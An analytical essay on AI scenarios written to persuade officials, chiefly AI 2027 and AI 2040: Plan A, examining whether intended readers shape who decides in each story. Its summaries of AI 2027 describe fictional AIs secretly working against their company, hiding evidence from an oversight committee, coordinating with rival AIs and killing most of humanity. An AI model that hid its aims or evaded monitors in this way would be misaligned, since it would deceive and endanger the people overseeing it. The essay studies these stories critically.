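# AI scenarios written to persuade officials and executives, and how their intended readers shape who decides in the story

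## What these scenarios are and how to tell whether readers shaped the cast

An AI scenario is a step-by-step account of one possible future for artificial intelligence, usually with dates. Researchers, former employees of AI companies, think tanks and government offices all write them. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. In many scenarios, the outcome depends on the choices of very few people, such as a president, a handful of advisers and the head of one AI company. These are also the people many of the writers most want to persuade. Perhaps the writers put them at the centre for that reason, or perhaps they simply expect these people to make the decisions when the time comes. The reason matters because, if it was to persuade them, a scenario's picture of who can steer AI partly reflects who was meant to read it.

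### Scenarios, forecasts and policy papers

Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, collected statements of the form "a scenario is…" from the scenario planning literature and combined them into one definition. It describes scenarios as possible and plausible stories about the future and the outside forces at work in it, which come in sets whose members are real alternatives to one another. AI scenarios written to persuade fit most of this definition but fit the last part badly, since many follow a single path, sometimes with two endings.

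A scenario differs from fiction in its intent. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, described an early writing workshop. Some participants wrote dated timelines starting from the present, while others wrote a day in the life of a character in 2035. Kokotajlo thinks most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his kind of scenario is an attempt to guess what will happen.

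Forecasters more often estimate the date or probability of a single event than write a scenario. In a large survey of AI researchers, for instance, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss that survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, and point to a weakness of such estimates. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns almost nothing about whether a given policy would change that chance. A scenario connects policies to outcomes because its writers have to show who acts and what follows.

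Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes it less likely to happen exactly as written. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the steps before it. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. With twenty such steps, it is about 1 per cent. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of events following *AI 2027* exactly is "extremely small". Readers also can't easily see which steps the writers feel sure of. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that nobody wants to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most paid work as well as people can.

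This affects who appears in the story. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a president will make the crucial choice, a 30 per cent chance that a company board will, a 20 per cent chance that Congress will and a 10 per cent chance that a court will. A forecast can include all four probabilities, but in a story the writer has to give the choice to somebody. The writer will probably choose the president, and the story will then leave out the 60 per cent chance that someone else decides.

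A policy paper, unlike a scenario, argues for a measure in general terms, and a busy official can skim its main points in a minute. The AI Futures Project argues that many such proposals fail when someone tries to write a story in which they help. For example, while drafting its own scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then noticed that neither country would have the technology to check that the other was complying, so it added a crash programme to develop that technology to an earlier chapter.

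A scenario can be a forecast of what its writers expect to happen or a recommendation of what they think should happen. *AI 2027* is a forecast by its writers' own description. The AI Futures Project describes a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as an illustration of its recommendation to US policymakers. A recommendation usually shows its addressees making the decisions because it advises them on what to do, but it is harder to explain why a forecast would give its intended readers that role.

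Either way, the writers usually have a theory of change. *What is Theory of Change?*, an introductory guide, defines this as an account of how and why people expect a desired change to happen in a particular setting. The UK government's *Magenta Book*, its manual for evaluating public programmes, asks planners to spell out the causal chain, the main actors, the conditions for success and the assumptions behind each step. For a scenario, the chain is that people read the text, they act on it, and their actions change the future. The manual also suggests working out how the chain could fail. Kokotajlo described one such possibility to Sun. He worried that AI companies would use *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors and spend the money on going faster, but he judged that wider public awareness was worth the risk.

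### The plot that most of them share

Most of these texts have a similar plot. An American company builds AI that is good at AI research. The AI helps build a better successor, which helps build a still better one, and progress accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every kind of thinking task. Meanwhile, the company's researchers cannot tell whether the AI has the goals they tried to give it. A Chinese rival is months behind or has stolen a copy of the AI.

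A scenario's branch point is the moment when it splits into different endings, and whoever chooses there has the most important role in the story. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, retells *AI 2027* with the company's leadership facing an impossible choice at the climax between stopping, which may hand the lead to China, and carrying on, which may mean losing control of the AI.

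### Four explanations for a small cast

A scenario's cast is the people and organizations that appear in it. A decider is a cast member whose choice changes the outcome; other members only react to events or suffer the result. The intended readers are the people the writers want to inform or persuade, who may differ from the people who actually read the scenario.

One explanation is that writers have insiders make the key decisions because insiders are the intended readers. An official who reads about a president hesitating where the story branches may start thinking about what to advise when a real president faces that choice.

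A second explanation is that the writers may simply expect these people to decide, because they think events will move fast and in secret. In *AI 2027*, knowledge of one powerful AI stays with the company's inner circle, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies, and the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". If events do unfold this way, an accurate story would have a small cast regardless of its intended readers.

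Storytelling also favors a small cast, because a reader can follow one boardroom more easily than five. *AI 2027* puts a single fictional company, OpenBrain, in the lead and keeps its competitors in the background. Its writers say they invented the company to avoid singling out a real one, but the choice also kept the cast small.

Writers may instead cast the people they know. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, and according to the AI Futures Project, Thomas Larsen founded an advocacy organisation for AI safety policy. Kokotajlo told Sun that they consulted Washington think-tank staff and some congressional staffers, among others, on *AI 2027*. Other fields draw their writers more widely. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, found that non-experts created the scenarios alone in 20 per cent of the works it covered and with experts in another 27 per cent.

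Scenarios may resemble each other because their writers are in similar positions, and not because they chose the same tactics. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a similar argument about essays on the future of civilisation by the chief executives of two competing AI firms. The essays share a structure even though the firms differ in culture and attitude to risk, and the paper attributes this to the position such firms occupy rather than to a communication strategy.

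Several of these explanations can hold at once. A former company researcher may know the executives, expect them to decide, and want to persuade them. The intended readers and the deciders in the story may also match because of a common cause. Writers who believe that the White House will decide have good reason both to address it and to put it in the story, so the two would match even if neither had shaped the other.

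### Marking the cast

Marking every text in the same way helps one get beyond impressions. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) asked the same questions of three AI manifestos: one warning of extinction, one calling for faster technological progress, and one concerned with present-day harms. The questions included how different social groups shape technology or feel its effects, who wins and loses, and how much room remains for human choice. They did not ask whom each manifesto was for, the question that matters most for scenarios.

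To check whether readers shaped the cast, an analyst first lists every actor in the scenario, including crowds, legislatures, foreign governments and AI systems. An actor counts as a decider if the text shows that it has at least two options and the ending depends on which it chooses. All other actors count as reacting. The analyst then notes who chooses at the branch point and compares them with the scenario's readers, both those the writers name and the people who actually read it.

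Finding out who a scenario was written for can take some research. In one well-documented case, the team briefed officials directly as its "intended audience", according to Manifund's *ai scenarios for eu policymakers*, a page on a charitable funding site. The intended readers of the AI Futures Project's blog are less clear, and a commenter on one essay there asked who the posts were for, saying the question was sincere.

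### What would count for and against

Political scientists who study single cases classify evidence by how strongly it supports or undermines a hypothesis. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes a "hoop" test, which eliminates a hypothesis that fails it but does little for one that passes. Passing a "smoking-gun" test confirms a hypothesis, while failing only weakens it somewhat. A "straw in the wind" makes a hypothesis only slightly more or less plausible. Collier warns against applying the labels rigidly, and a later addendum to the article stresses that rival explanations need not exclude each other.

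If a text for officials gives officials nothing to decide, we can rule out that its writers centred them in order to persuade them. But a match between intended readers and deciders is only weak evidence of that motive. The writers may also have made officials the deciders because they believe officials will make the real decisions, because it keeps the story simple, or because officials are the people they know.

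An admission by the writers is better evidence. If they say they gave the president the choice so that the president's staff would take notice, that is close to proof that readers shaped the cast. A denial is weaker evidence, since writers who think of themselves as forecasters may not notice their audience's influence.

Drafts can be equally good evidence if they show that a passage was cut or moved to suit a particular reader, and that the change affected who decides in the story. Kokotajlo told Sun that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* several times to make it more engaging, while the events remained the team's best guess. Making the prose livelier is not evidence that readers shaped the cast. Few writers publish their drafts, so a lack of such evidence is only weak evidence that readers had no influence.

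The most useful comparison is between two texts that one author wrote for different readers. The author's acquaintances and beliefs stay roughly the same, so there are fewer possible explanations if the texts differ in who decides. Other differences can still confound the comparison, since the texts may be written years apart, and the first may be a forecast while the second is a recommendation.

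The main evidence against the idea that readers shape the cast would be other writers giving the same readers a different cast. An author who keeps the same cast for quite different readers would also count against it. Planning scenarios, which give an organisation several contrasting futures to test its plans against, allow the first comparison. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) and *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, both address policymakers. *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government, so writing for officials does not by itself put officials at the centre. The omission still serves those readers, because it leaves them free to try out their own policies. The cast may therefore depend more on what the writers want readers to do than on who the readers are.

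### The marking on an invented story

Here is a scenario of five sentences, made up for the purpose.

> In March an American company, Northlight, trains an AI that can do most of its own research. A safety engineer finds signs that the AI is hiding its aims, and the chief executive, who could have buried the finding, takes it to the White House. China's government hears of the AI and orders Chinese companies to catch up. Crowds in a dozen American cities march for a halt. The president listens to two advisers, one for a pause and one against, and orders the pause. Congress holds hearings in the summer, and by winter the two countries have signed a treaty.

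| Actor | Part in the story | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Does research, seems to hide its aims | Reacts |
| Safety engineer | Finds the signs | Reacts |
| Chief executive | Could bury the finding, reports it | Decider |
| Chinese government | Orders a catch-up effort, signs a treaty | Reacts |
| Marchers | Demand a halt | React |
| Two advisers | Argue for and against a pause | React |
| President | Could let the AI run, orders a pause | Decider, chooses at the branch point |
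| Congress | Holds hearings afterwards | Reacts |

Some of these marks are debatable. The rest of the story depends on the engineer's discovery, but the story never shows the engineer making a choice. One adviser would count as a decider if the text showed that adviser changing the president's mind. China's government could refuse to sign a treaty in real life, but the story never raises that possibility. The marks describe only the story, and a difference that large between the story and the world is worth recording. The marchers are clearly not deciders, because the ending would be the same without them.

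Now suppose the author wrote the story for White House staff. The president chooses at the branch point, which is consistent with the intended readers having shaped the cast but doesn't confirm it. The case would be much stronger if there were an earlier draft in which the marchers pushed Congress into passing the pause, along with a note from a White House reviewer asking for a version the staff could use. It would also be stronger if the same author had sold a version to a trade-union magazine in which Northlight's technicians refuse to run the AI. It would be weaker if a second writer, also addressing White House staff, had left the decision to a federal judge. If both the union version and the judge version existed, we could reasonably conclude something about the first author's habits, but little about scenarios for the White House in general.

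## AI 2027: a forecast that reached the Vice President

Real scenarios are harder to mark than the Northlight story. *AI 2027* is a good place to start because its writers have described in unusual detail how they made it. They published it on 3 April 2025, and within about seven weeks US Vice President JD Vance had told an interviewer he had read it. The writers maintain that they were predicting, not urging anyone to act. Some readers don't believe that, or think it makes no difference.

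### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a blog post in 2021. It took him roughly two months of half-time work, and in it he promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), OpenAI hired him a year later and limited what he could say in public, so the sequel had to wait until he left in 2024. Kokotajlo told Sun that *AI 2027* took about five people working full time for more than half a year.

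The team worked forwards from the end of 2024, asking what would happen next in each period. When they reached the stranger events of 2027, they played war games to get ideas. Once they had an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. This method probably favours people who are already powerful, because a writer who starts from the present already has the current president and companies in the story, and needs a special reason to bring in anybody else.

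More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft of *AI 2027* at the end of that month. The writers say their reviewers included dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens more in technical work. After publication, a climate researcher complained that disaster scenarios in climate science get much more outside review. One of the writers replied that no other AI scenario came close to theirs in rigour, but liked the idea of publishing sceptics' critiques alongside future scenarios.

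The political events in AI 2027 had the least support. Sun pointed out that the team had published detailed forecasts of computing power and timelines but none of political events, on which much of the story depends. Kokotajlo replied that nobody the team had consulted in Washington knew what to expect, so it used its best guess. In one of the two endings, for example, the sitting Vice President wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo told Sun that this means Vance, and that he isn't at all confident Vance will even run.

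One change between drafts did affect who acts in the story. Kokotajlo thinks that SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, became law in an earlier draft. The bill failed in real life, and the published scenario has basically no meaningful regulation of AI. So a state government dropped out of the story because of the news, not because of the intended readers. This is only one case, and it relies on Kokotajlo's memory.

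Alexander spent a couple of months rewriting the scenario, and his co-writers credit him with "the fun parts of the story". He claims no credit for the forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027* he hoped that his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo, and he compared his role on a podcast about the scenario to that of a Hollywood actor discussing a famine alongside an aid expert. The team worked to attract readers among people who follow blogs and podcasts. That would be an unusual way to approach the White House, but the scenario did reach the Vice President.

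### What the writers say they were doing

In their introduction, the writers say their goal is "predictive accuracy" and call the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation". They add in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this," they write, and they hope the events they describe never happen. They do want readers to have a broad conversation about where AI is heading and how to steer it.

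Kokotajlo told Sun that he had no particular lesson in mind while writing, though he hopes people will draw some. He compared the world to a bus heading for a cliff, and thought the best hope was to talk about the cliff and get the driver to brake. In this comparison, he was addressing the many passengers rather than the one driver. If the whole team saw it that way, they wrote mostly for people they did not expect to make the decisions. That is some evidence against the idea that they put officials at the centre of the story to persuade official readers.

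The cast may also be small because the team finds unusual decision-makers less plausible, a standard that tends to favor stories about the usual ones. The team offered prizes for alternative scenarios and received about 15, most of which Kokotajlo considered poor. In one entry, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance. Kokotajlo would take off a few points for plausibility, though he noted that Vance had said he wanted the Pope to be more involved in AI.

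### Who decides

Agent-4, an AI built by the fictional company OpenBrain, arrives in September 2027. It is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. The safety team finds signs of this and wants to stop using it. Others at OpenBrain object that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo. The White House then has OpenBrain accept a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The story branches when the committee must choose whether to keep using Agent-4.

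*AI 2027* has about 21 actors across its two endings, counting minor figures as part of their organisations. Six are deciders and three are borderline.

| Actor | What they choose or do | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| President | Declines to nationalise OpenBrain; later chooses between racing China and making a deal | Decider |
| OpenBrain's leaders | Keep Agent-2 secret; keep Agent-4 running after the first warnings | Decider |
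| Oversight Committee | Votes on whether to go on using Agent-4 | Decider, chooses at the branch point |
| China's leaders | Weigh when to steal an American AI, and take Agent-2 | Decider |
| Heads of rival US companies | Could resist a forced merger, but bargain and accept (slowdown ending only) | Decider |
| The AIs | Agent-4 designs its successor to serve itself; later AIs strike deals with each other | Decider |
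| President's advisers | Argue successfully against nationalising OpenBrain | Borderline |
| Whistleblower | Leaks the safety team's memo | Borderline |
| OpenBrain's employees | Protest when the White House thinks of replacing the chief executive | Borderline |

The other twelve react: OpenBrain's safety team, outside evaluators, Congress, the American public, marchers in Washington, the *New York Times*, investors, AI safety campaigners, the US military and intelligence agencies, foreign governments other than China's, protesters in China, and the Vice President. Apart from the AIs, every clear decider runs a government or a company, or sits on a committee of people who do. A stricter or looser count would change the totals slightly, but probably not this main result.

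The whistleblower is the hardest to classify. The leak takes up one sentence, with no name, motive or sign of hesitation. The reader never sees a second option, so strictly this person doesn't count under the rule. Yet it is hard to imagine someone leaking a secret without choosing to, and OpenBrain has already pushed out employees who sympathise with AI safety for fear that they might leak. The leak reveals Agent-4's existence to the public, sets off the backlash and helps bring in the government, though the White House was already nervous about OpenBrain's power and might have stepped in anyway, perhaps later. Under a looser rule, the whistleblower would be the most consequential person in the story who isn't in charge of anything.

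The employees also change a decision. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after "intense employee protests". The chief executive stays, pretends to be neutral, and proposes a compromise that lets OpenBrain continue at almost full speed with some extra safety training. A White House appointee might have argued for something else, and two votes would have been enough to change the result, but AI 2027 doesn't connect the protests to the outcome.

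In AI 2027, Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the safety team, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. But it passes no laws, except for some payments to displaced workers in one ending. In a footnote, the writers say they think Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. This is direct evidence that the story has insiders make the decisions because the writers expect them to do so in reality.

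The public dislikes OpenBrain from early on. In July 2027, 25 per cent of Americans approve of the company and 60 per cent disapprove. The White House knows this. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and goes back to the race with China. AI 2027 gives half a sentence to the 10,000-person march in Washington late in 2026, which affects the plot even less than the poor ratings do.

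### The two endings

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Only two members would have to switch sides to turn one result into the other. AI 2027 doesn't identify the ten members or show how the officials and the executives split, so a reader can't tell whether the government or the company decided the outcome.

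After the vote to keep racing, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which works out what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. In November 2027 China's leader, frightened by evidence that the AIs have the wrong goals, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods. The writers think humans probably lose their last plausible chance of control by the end of that year. In mid-2030 an AI that the American and Chinese AIs designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

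After the slowdown vote, OpenBrain cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the AI lying and shuts it down. The President then merges the computing power of five rival companies into OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 per cent. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. An AI adviser sets out three options, which are doing nothing, racing China or making a deal, and the President chooses to race. The two countries' AIs avert war by negotiating a treaty in the summer of 2028.

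In the better ending of *AI 2027*, the Vice President campaigns but makes no decision that changes the outcome, and voters never get to choose who controls the AIs. He trails badly in March 2028, recovers after the treaty and wins easily. When voters at town halls ask him who controls the AIs, he mentions a group of experts without giving details. His opponent wants Congress to have control. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow, and the writers agree. They leave open whether the committee eventually gives up its power or keeps it for good.

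AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to "immense public pressure" and the committee members' own fears about Agent-4. The two endings share everything up to the vote, including the leak, the subpoenas and the public anger, and in the race ending the committee continues despite the same pressure. That pressure may explain why the vote was close, but it can't explain why the committee stopped in one ending and went on in the other.

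The team wrote the race ending first, as their guess at what would happen, without aiming at any particular outcome. They then wanted a more hopeful ending, which was harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a bad starting position. The slowdown ending is therefore their guess at the likeliest route to an outcome they had chosen in advance. That route begins at the same committee meeting as the race ending, so hardly anyone outside the room has time to influence what happens. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was planning two more endings that would branch off earlier. An earlier branch point would at least give a legislature time to pass a law.

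Readers' feelings may have had some influence here. When a commenter raised the effect of such stories on people's mental health, one of the writers pointed to the slowdown ending and hoped it had helped. But the remark came afterwards, and it concerns how the story ends, not who decides in it.

Another reader questioned the branch point itself. Agent-4 is superhuman at research and trusted throughout the company, so it might well persuade the committee not to vote against it. One of the writers called this a good objection and said he had considered it before publication but left the story unchanged. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but mediocre at office politics, or that the committee might decide out of its sight. Even if neither is true, he said, the objection counts only against the slowdown ending, because the AI persuades people in the race ending anyway. The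 reply is reasonable, but it implies that a human vote is one of the less certain parts of the story.

### Whether it is advocacy anyway

In 2025 a writer who wanted AI safety groups to advertise their ideas more praised the main text of *AI 2027* as an advocacy document. The writer argued that because a green button on the site leads to the good ending and a red one to the bad ending, readers will conclude that the events behind the green button ought to happen. Those events include the White House centralising computing power and bringing in outside oversight. The story is concrete enough for particular officials, such as the Vice President, to picture themselves doing these things, so in the writer's view it works as a pitch to them, whether or not the team intended one. The writer also liked that the team had moved its research to separate pages for anyone still curious after the story.

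This argument about the story's effect on readers is plausible, though the writer cited no official who had reacted that way. But it is weak evidence of why these characters are in the story. Someone who sincerely predicted that the White House would take control of AI would write the same concrete scenes, and White House officials could picture themselves in them just as easily.

The computer scientist Ben Recht makes a more general complaint. According to Sun's summary in *forecasts vs. fiction*, Recht thinks that forecasts, like surveys of experts, mix evidence with advocacy, because the people who frame them always do so to advance their own goals. He has a point, since someone has to decide which question a forecast answers, and the AI Futures Project chose to ask about superintelligence rather than, for instance, wages in call centres. But if every forecast is partly advocacy, his complaint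 doesn't distinguish this scenario from any other or show which parts of the story the writers' goals affected. The dates, technology and characters could all be honest guesses even if the question was loaded.

A third critic focused more on where the team's assumptions came from than on its goals. In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, this critic said the assumptions were well suited to an OpenAI pitch for money. A commenter quoted the footnote on self-fulfilling prophecy and pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. The critic answered that leaving proves he had one serious disagreement with the company, but doesn't prove that he dropped its other beliefs. This fits the possibility that writers give roles to people they know, since a former OpenAI employee might easily overrate how much one AI company matters. That explanation would apply equally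 to a text with no persuasive purpose.

The writers have replied to the charge of advocacy mostly by disowning the slowdown ending. They say they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch, and that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions and shows people muddling through with a lot of luck. In their view, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it, and they invite both companies to write down what they want instead. They promised that their own recommendations would be quite different, and later published them in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

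However, in the same passage the writers say that the "slowdown" choice is better than the "race" choice. That is a recommendation about the decision the whole story leads up to. An official who concluded that a committee in that position should vote to slow down would have understood them correctly.

The footnote has another gap, because it addresses only the suspicion that the team predicted what it wanted in order to bring it about. Sun defends the team on similar grounds, doubting that they want everyone to die. But people who issue warnings also describe what they don't want, in the hope that somebody will prevent it, and Kokotajlo's remarks about the bus express that hope. A team can try hard to be accurate and still want its forecast to fail, which seems the fairest reading of *AI 2027*. The writers have said they wanted to change what people do, but the record of how they wrote it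 contains no case of them choosing who makes a decision in the story for a reader's sake.

### Why the story stayed in 2027

The writers knowingly let the story differ from the forecast only on the date. When the project began in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion, the point when AI research by AIs takes off, was 2027. By publication it was 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says they kept the story's date because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change".

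A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still have a median of 2028. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to the years up to 2026 combined, 25 per cent to 2027 and 20 per cent to 2028, and spreads the remaining 45 per cent thinly over later years. The running total is 35 per cent at the end of 2027 and 55 per cent at the end of 2028, so the median falls in 2028. Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that about four in five of the futures they imagined would go more slowly.

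The choice of year also affects which officials appear in the story. The administration that took office in January 2025 will leave in January 2029, so a branch point in 2027 or 2028 falls under the same President. With a branch point in 2031, nobody could say who the President would be, and White House staff would be reading about their successors. By keeping the fast date, the team kept a story in which officials of 2025 could recognise themselves. Nothing suggests that they did it for that reason, and annoyance at the thought of redoing months of work is a believable reason, but the effect on an official reader would be the same.

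Their estimates have kept moving in both directions. In November 2025 the writers added a note to the site explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

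### Who read it

Most of the evidence about *AI 2027* shows that officials encountered the scenario, not that they acted on it. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, has interviewed Kokotajlo, and Vance has read the scenario, which shows interest at both ends of American politics. But politicians often interview people they already agree with, and an interview is at least as likely to spread a politician's opinion as to form it.

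Members of Congress have also begun to talk about AGI in terms familiar to the scenario's readers. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that no AI, American or Chinese, should come out "until we know it's safe". He was working on a bill to require that AGI share human values and obey the law. *AI 2027* may have contributed to this change, but so may the AI companies' own predictions, years of lobbying, or members' use of the products. Nothing in Krishnamoorthi's remarks points to the scenario in particular. Better evidence of its influence would be a memo that cites it, or an official who describes changing position after reading it.

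Vance is the best-documented reader. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his *New York Times* podcast, and shortly afterwards interviewed Vance in Rome, just after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV. In that episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. Axios' *First look* (2026) still mentioned this more than a year later, in a report on the team's next scenario. AI was a small part of the interview. In the chapter list for *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, "What worries Vance about AI" starts at 54 minutes, after immigration, the courts, trade and the budget bill, and lasts four and a half minutes.

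Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He may have had this concern before he read *AI 2027*, or the story may have strengthened it, since the people in the story who want to keep Agent-4 running give the committee the same reason.

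## AI 2040: Plan A, a recommendation addressed to governments

In July 2026 the team behind *AI 2027* published its recommendations, again as a story. Six people signed AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", including Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland from the earlier scenario. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, each country checks that the other is keeping its word, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors don't expect this to happen, and give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance, according to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

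"AI 2040: Plan A" centres on the President, which is unsurprising in a text that advises governments. It is less obvious why the advice takes the form of a deal between two leaders, and why American domestic politics plays so small a part in it.

### The story

AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The next President is alarmed by what recent AIs can do, but concludes that if the United States slows down alone, China will overtake it. The President therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, and China accepts. Each government still regulates its own companies but can see what the other's companies are doing. AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up their equipment, then resumes at a cautious pace.

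In the mid-2030s the two countries pause again, once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. They put these AIs to work on disease, poverty and making superintelligence safe. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and everyone lives on a "citizen's dividend". In Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Around 2040, once people trust the AIs enough, governments give them the final say over a few matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy.

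AI 2040 compares Plan A with four alternatives and describes these as the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence. In Plan B the United States sabotages Chinese AI, in Plan C it uses up its lead, in Plan D it races, and in Plan S everyone shuts AI down. No plan begins with a decision in Beijing or Brussels, so the choice is already the United States' when the story starts.

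### Good choices for America only

Alexander explains that the story is written so that America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever that benefits them. He attributes America's wisdom to "narrative fiat".

The rule meant the writers had to find reasons for China's choice. Alexander says this was one of the parts they worked hardest to justify. In his account, Chinese leaders share American worries about the speed of change, and since they are losing the race, an enforced tie would suit them. Kokotajlo was more cautious, telling 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously today and believe time is on their side. He thinks they might want a deal later if they came to fear that risk or realised they weren't going to catch up.

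*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blogger's round-up of the reception, reports one critic's view that China might accept equality with America but would refuse a deal that made American superiority permanent. This objection has some force, because Kokotajlo says the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout the story.

The writers didn't have to defend America's choice in the same way. Yet when the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked which country was less likely to want a deal, Kokotajlo said it was probably the United States, though he had no strong opinion. He explained that a country that is ahead will tend to think things are fine. The rule therefore assumes the agreement of the country he thinks is probably harder to persuade. This is reasonable in a recommendation, because advice to a government always supposes that the government follows it. But it makes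 the President an unusual decision-maker, who has several options but cannot choose a bad one.

These are the main actors in Alexander's and Kokotajlo's accounts, marked in the same way as before.

| Actor | What they choose or do | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| President | Could race, sabotage China or shut AI down; proposes a deal | Decider, chooses at the branch point |
| China's leaders | Could refuse or cheat; accept | Decider |
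| National regulators | Approve or block new AIs; in a side branch, wrongly approve dangerous ones | Decider |
| The AIs | Advise voters and officials; from 2040, hold the final say over nuclear weapons | Decider, but late |
| American voters | Elect a President in a campaign about AI; choose the citizen's dividend | Borderline |
| Presidential candidates | Face constant questions about AI and offer bolder and bolder ideas | Borderline |
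| AI companies | Train AIs under a limit that governments raise over time | React |
| Other countries | Join the deal in return for a share of the benefits | React |

The candidates are borderline deciders because they mostly respond to pressure during the campaign, but one of them becomes the President who makes the offer. A reader who commented on the blog post announcing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* quoted a line in which both candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas". Somebody is pushing them. If voters chose between a candidate who wanted a deal and one who wanted to race, the voters would be the most important deciders in the story, but Alexander's summary mentions no such contest. It simply supplies a "hypothetical wise statesman president".

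Voters have a clearer choice over the dividend, which Alexander writes is how "the electorate" solves mass unemployment. They make this choice after the deal has settled who controls AI, and trustworthy AI forecasters tell them that the recommended policies will work and that the alternatives are mass poverty or worse. Under the counting rule this is still a choice, since voters could have ignored the advice, but the choice changes how people live in the 2030s and has little effect on whether they survive.

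Even so, the public does more in Plan A than in *AI 2027*. This slightly weakens the idea that writers put their intended readers at the centre, since by Kokotajlo's account *AI 2027* was a warning to the public, while Plan A gives advice to governments. The comparison is imperfect, because *AI 2027* is a forecast and Plan A assumes that America, presumably including its voters, behaves well.

"AI 2040: Plan A" doesn't always strictly follow its rule that everyone outside America behaves realistically. To discourage cheating, it recommends that each country build some of its new data centres where its rival could destroy them without starting a war, and Kokotajlo suggested that China could build in Canada. One critic in the round-up couldn't imagine Canadian voters allowing it. Under the rule, those voters should behave realistically too, and they might well decide whether China could build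 there.

### Testing a policy by writing it out

On the scenario's website, the authors explain why they wrote it. They think that AI companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and that the companies have nothing close to an adequate plan for controlling it. They also think that even if the companies did keep control, a tiny group of people would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. The authors guess that the heads of the leading companies know this and carry on because they consider themselves the lesser evil. The authors would rather argue for something good, which they say can happen if enough people do the same.

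In October 2025 the AI Futures Project announced that it would publish a story alongside its policy arguments, partly to test those arguments through a method it calls scenario scrutiny. The writer supposes that a government adopts the policy, then describes what happens step by step, with everyone affected responding as they really would. If the writer can't continue the story, or can do so only by adding a stroke of luck, the policy has a weakness, and the writer must either change the policy or acknowledge the weakness.

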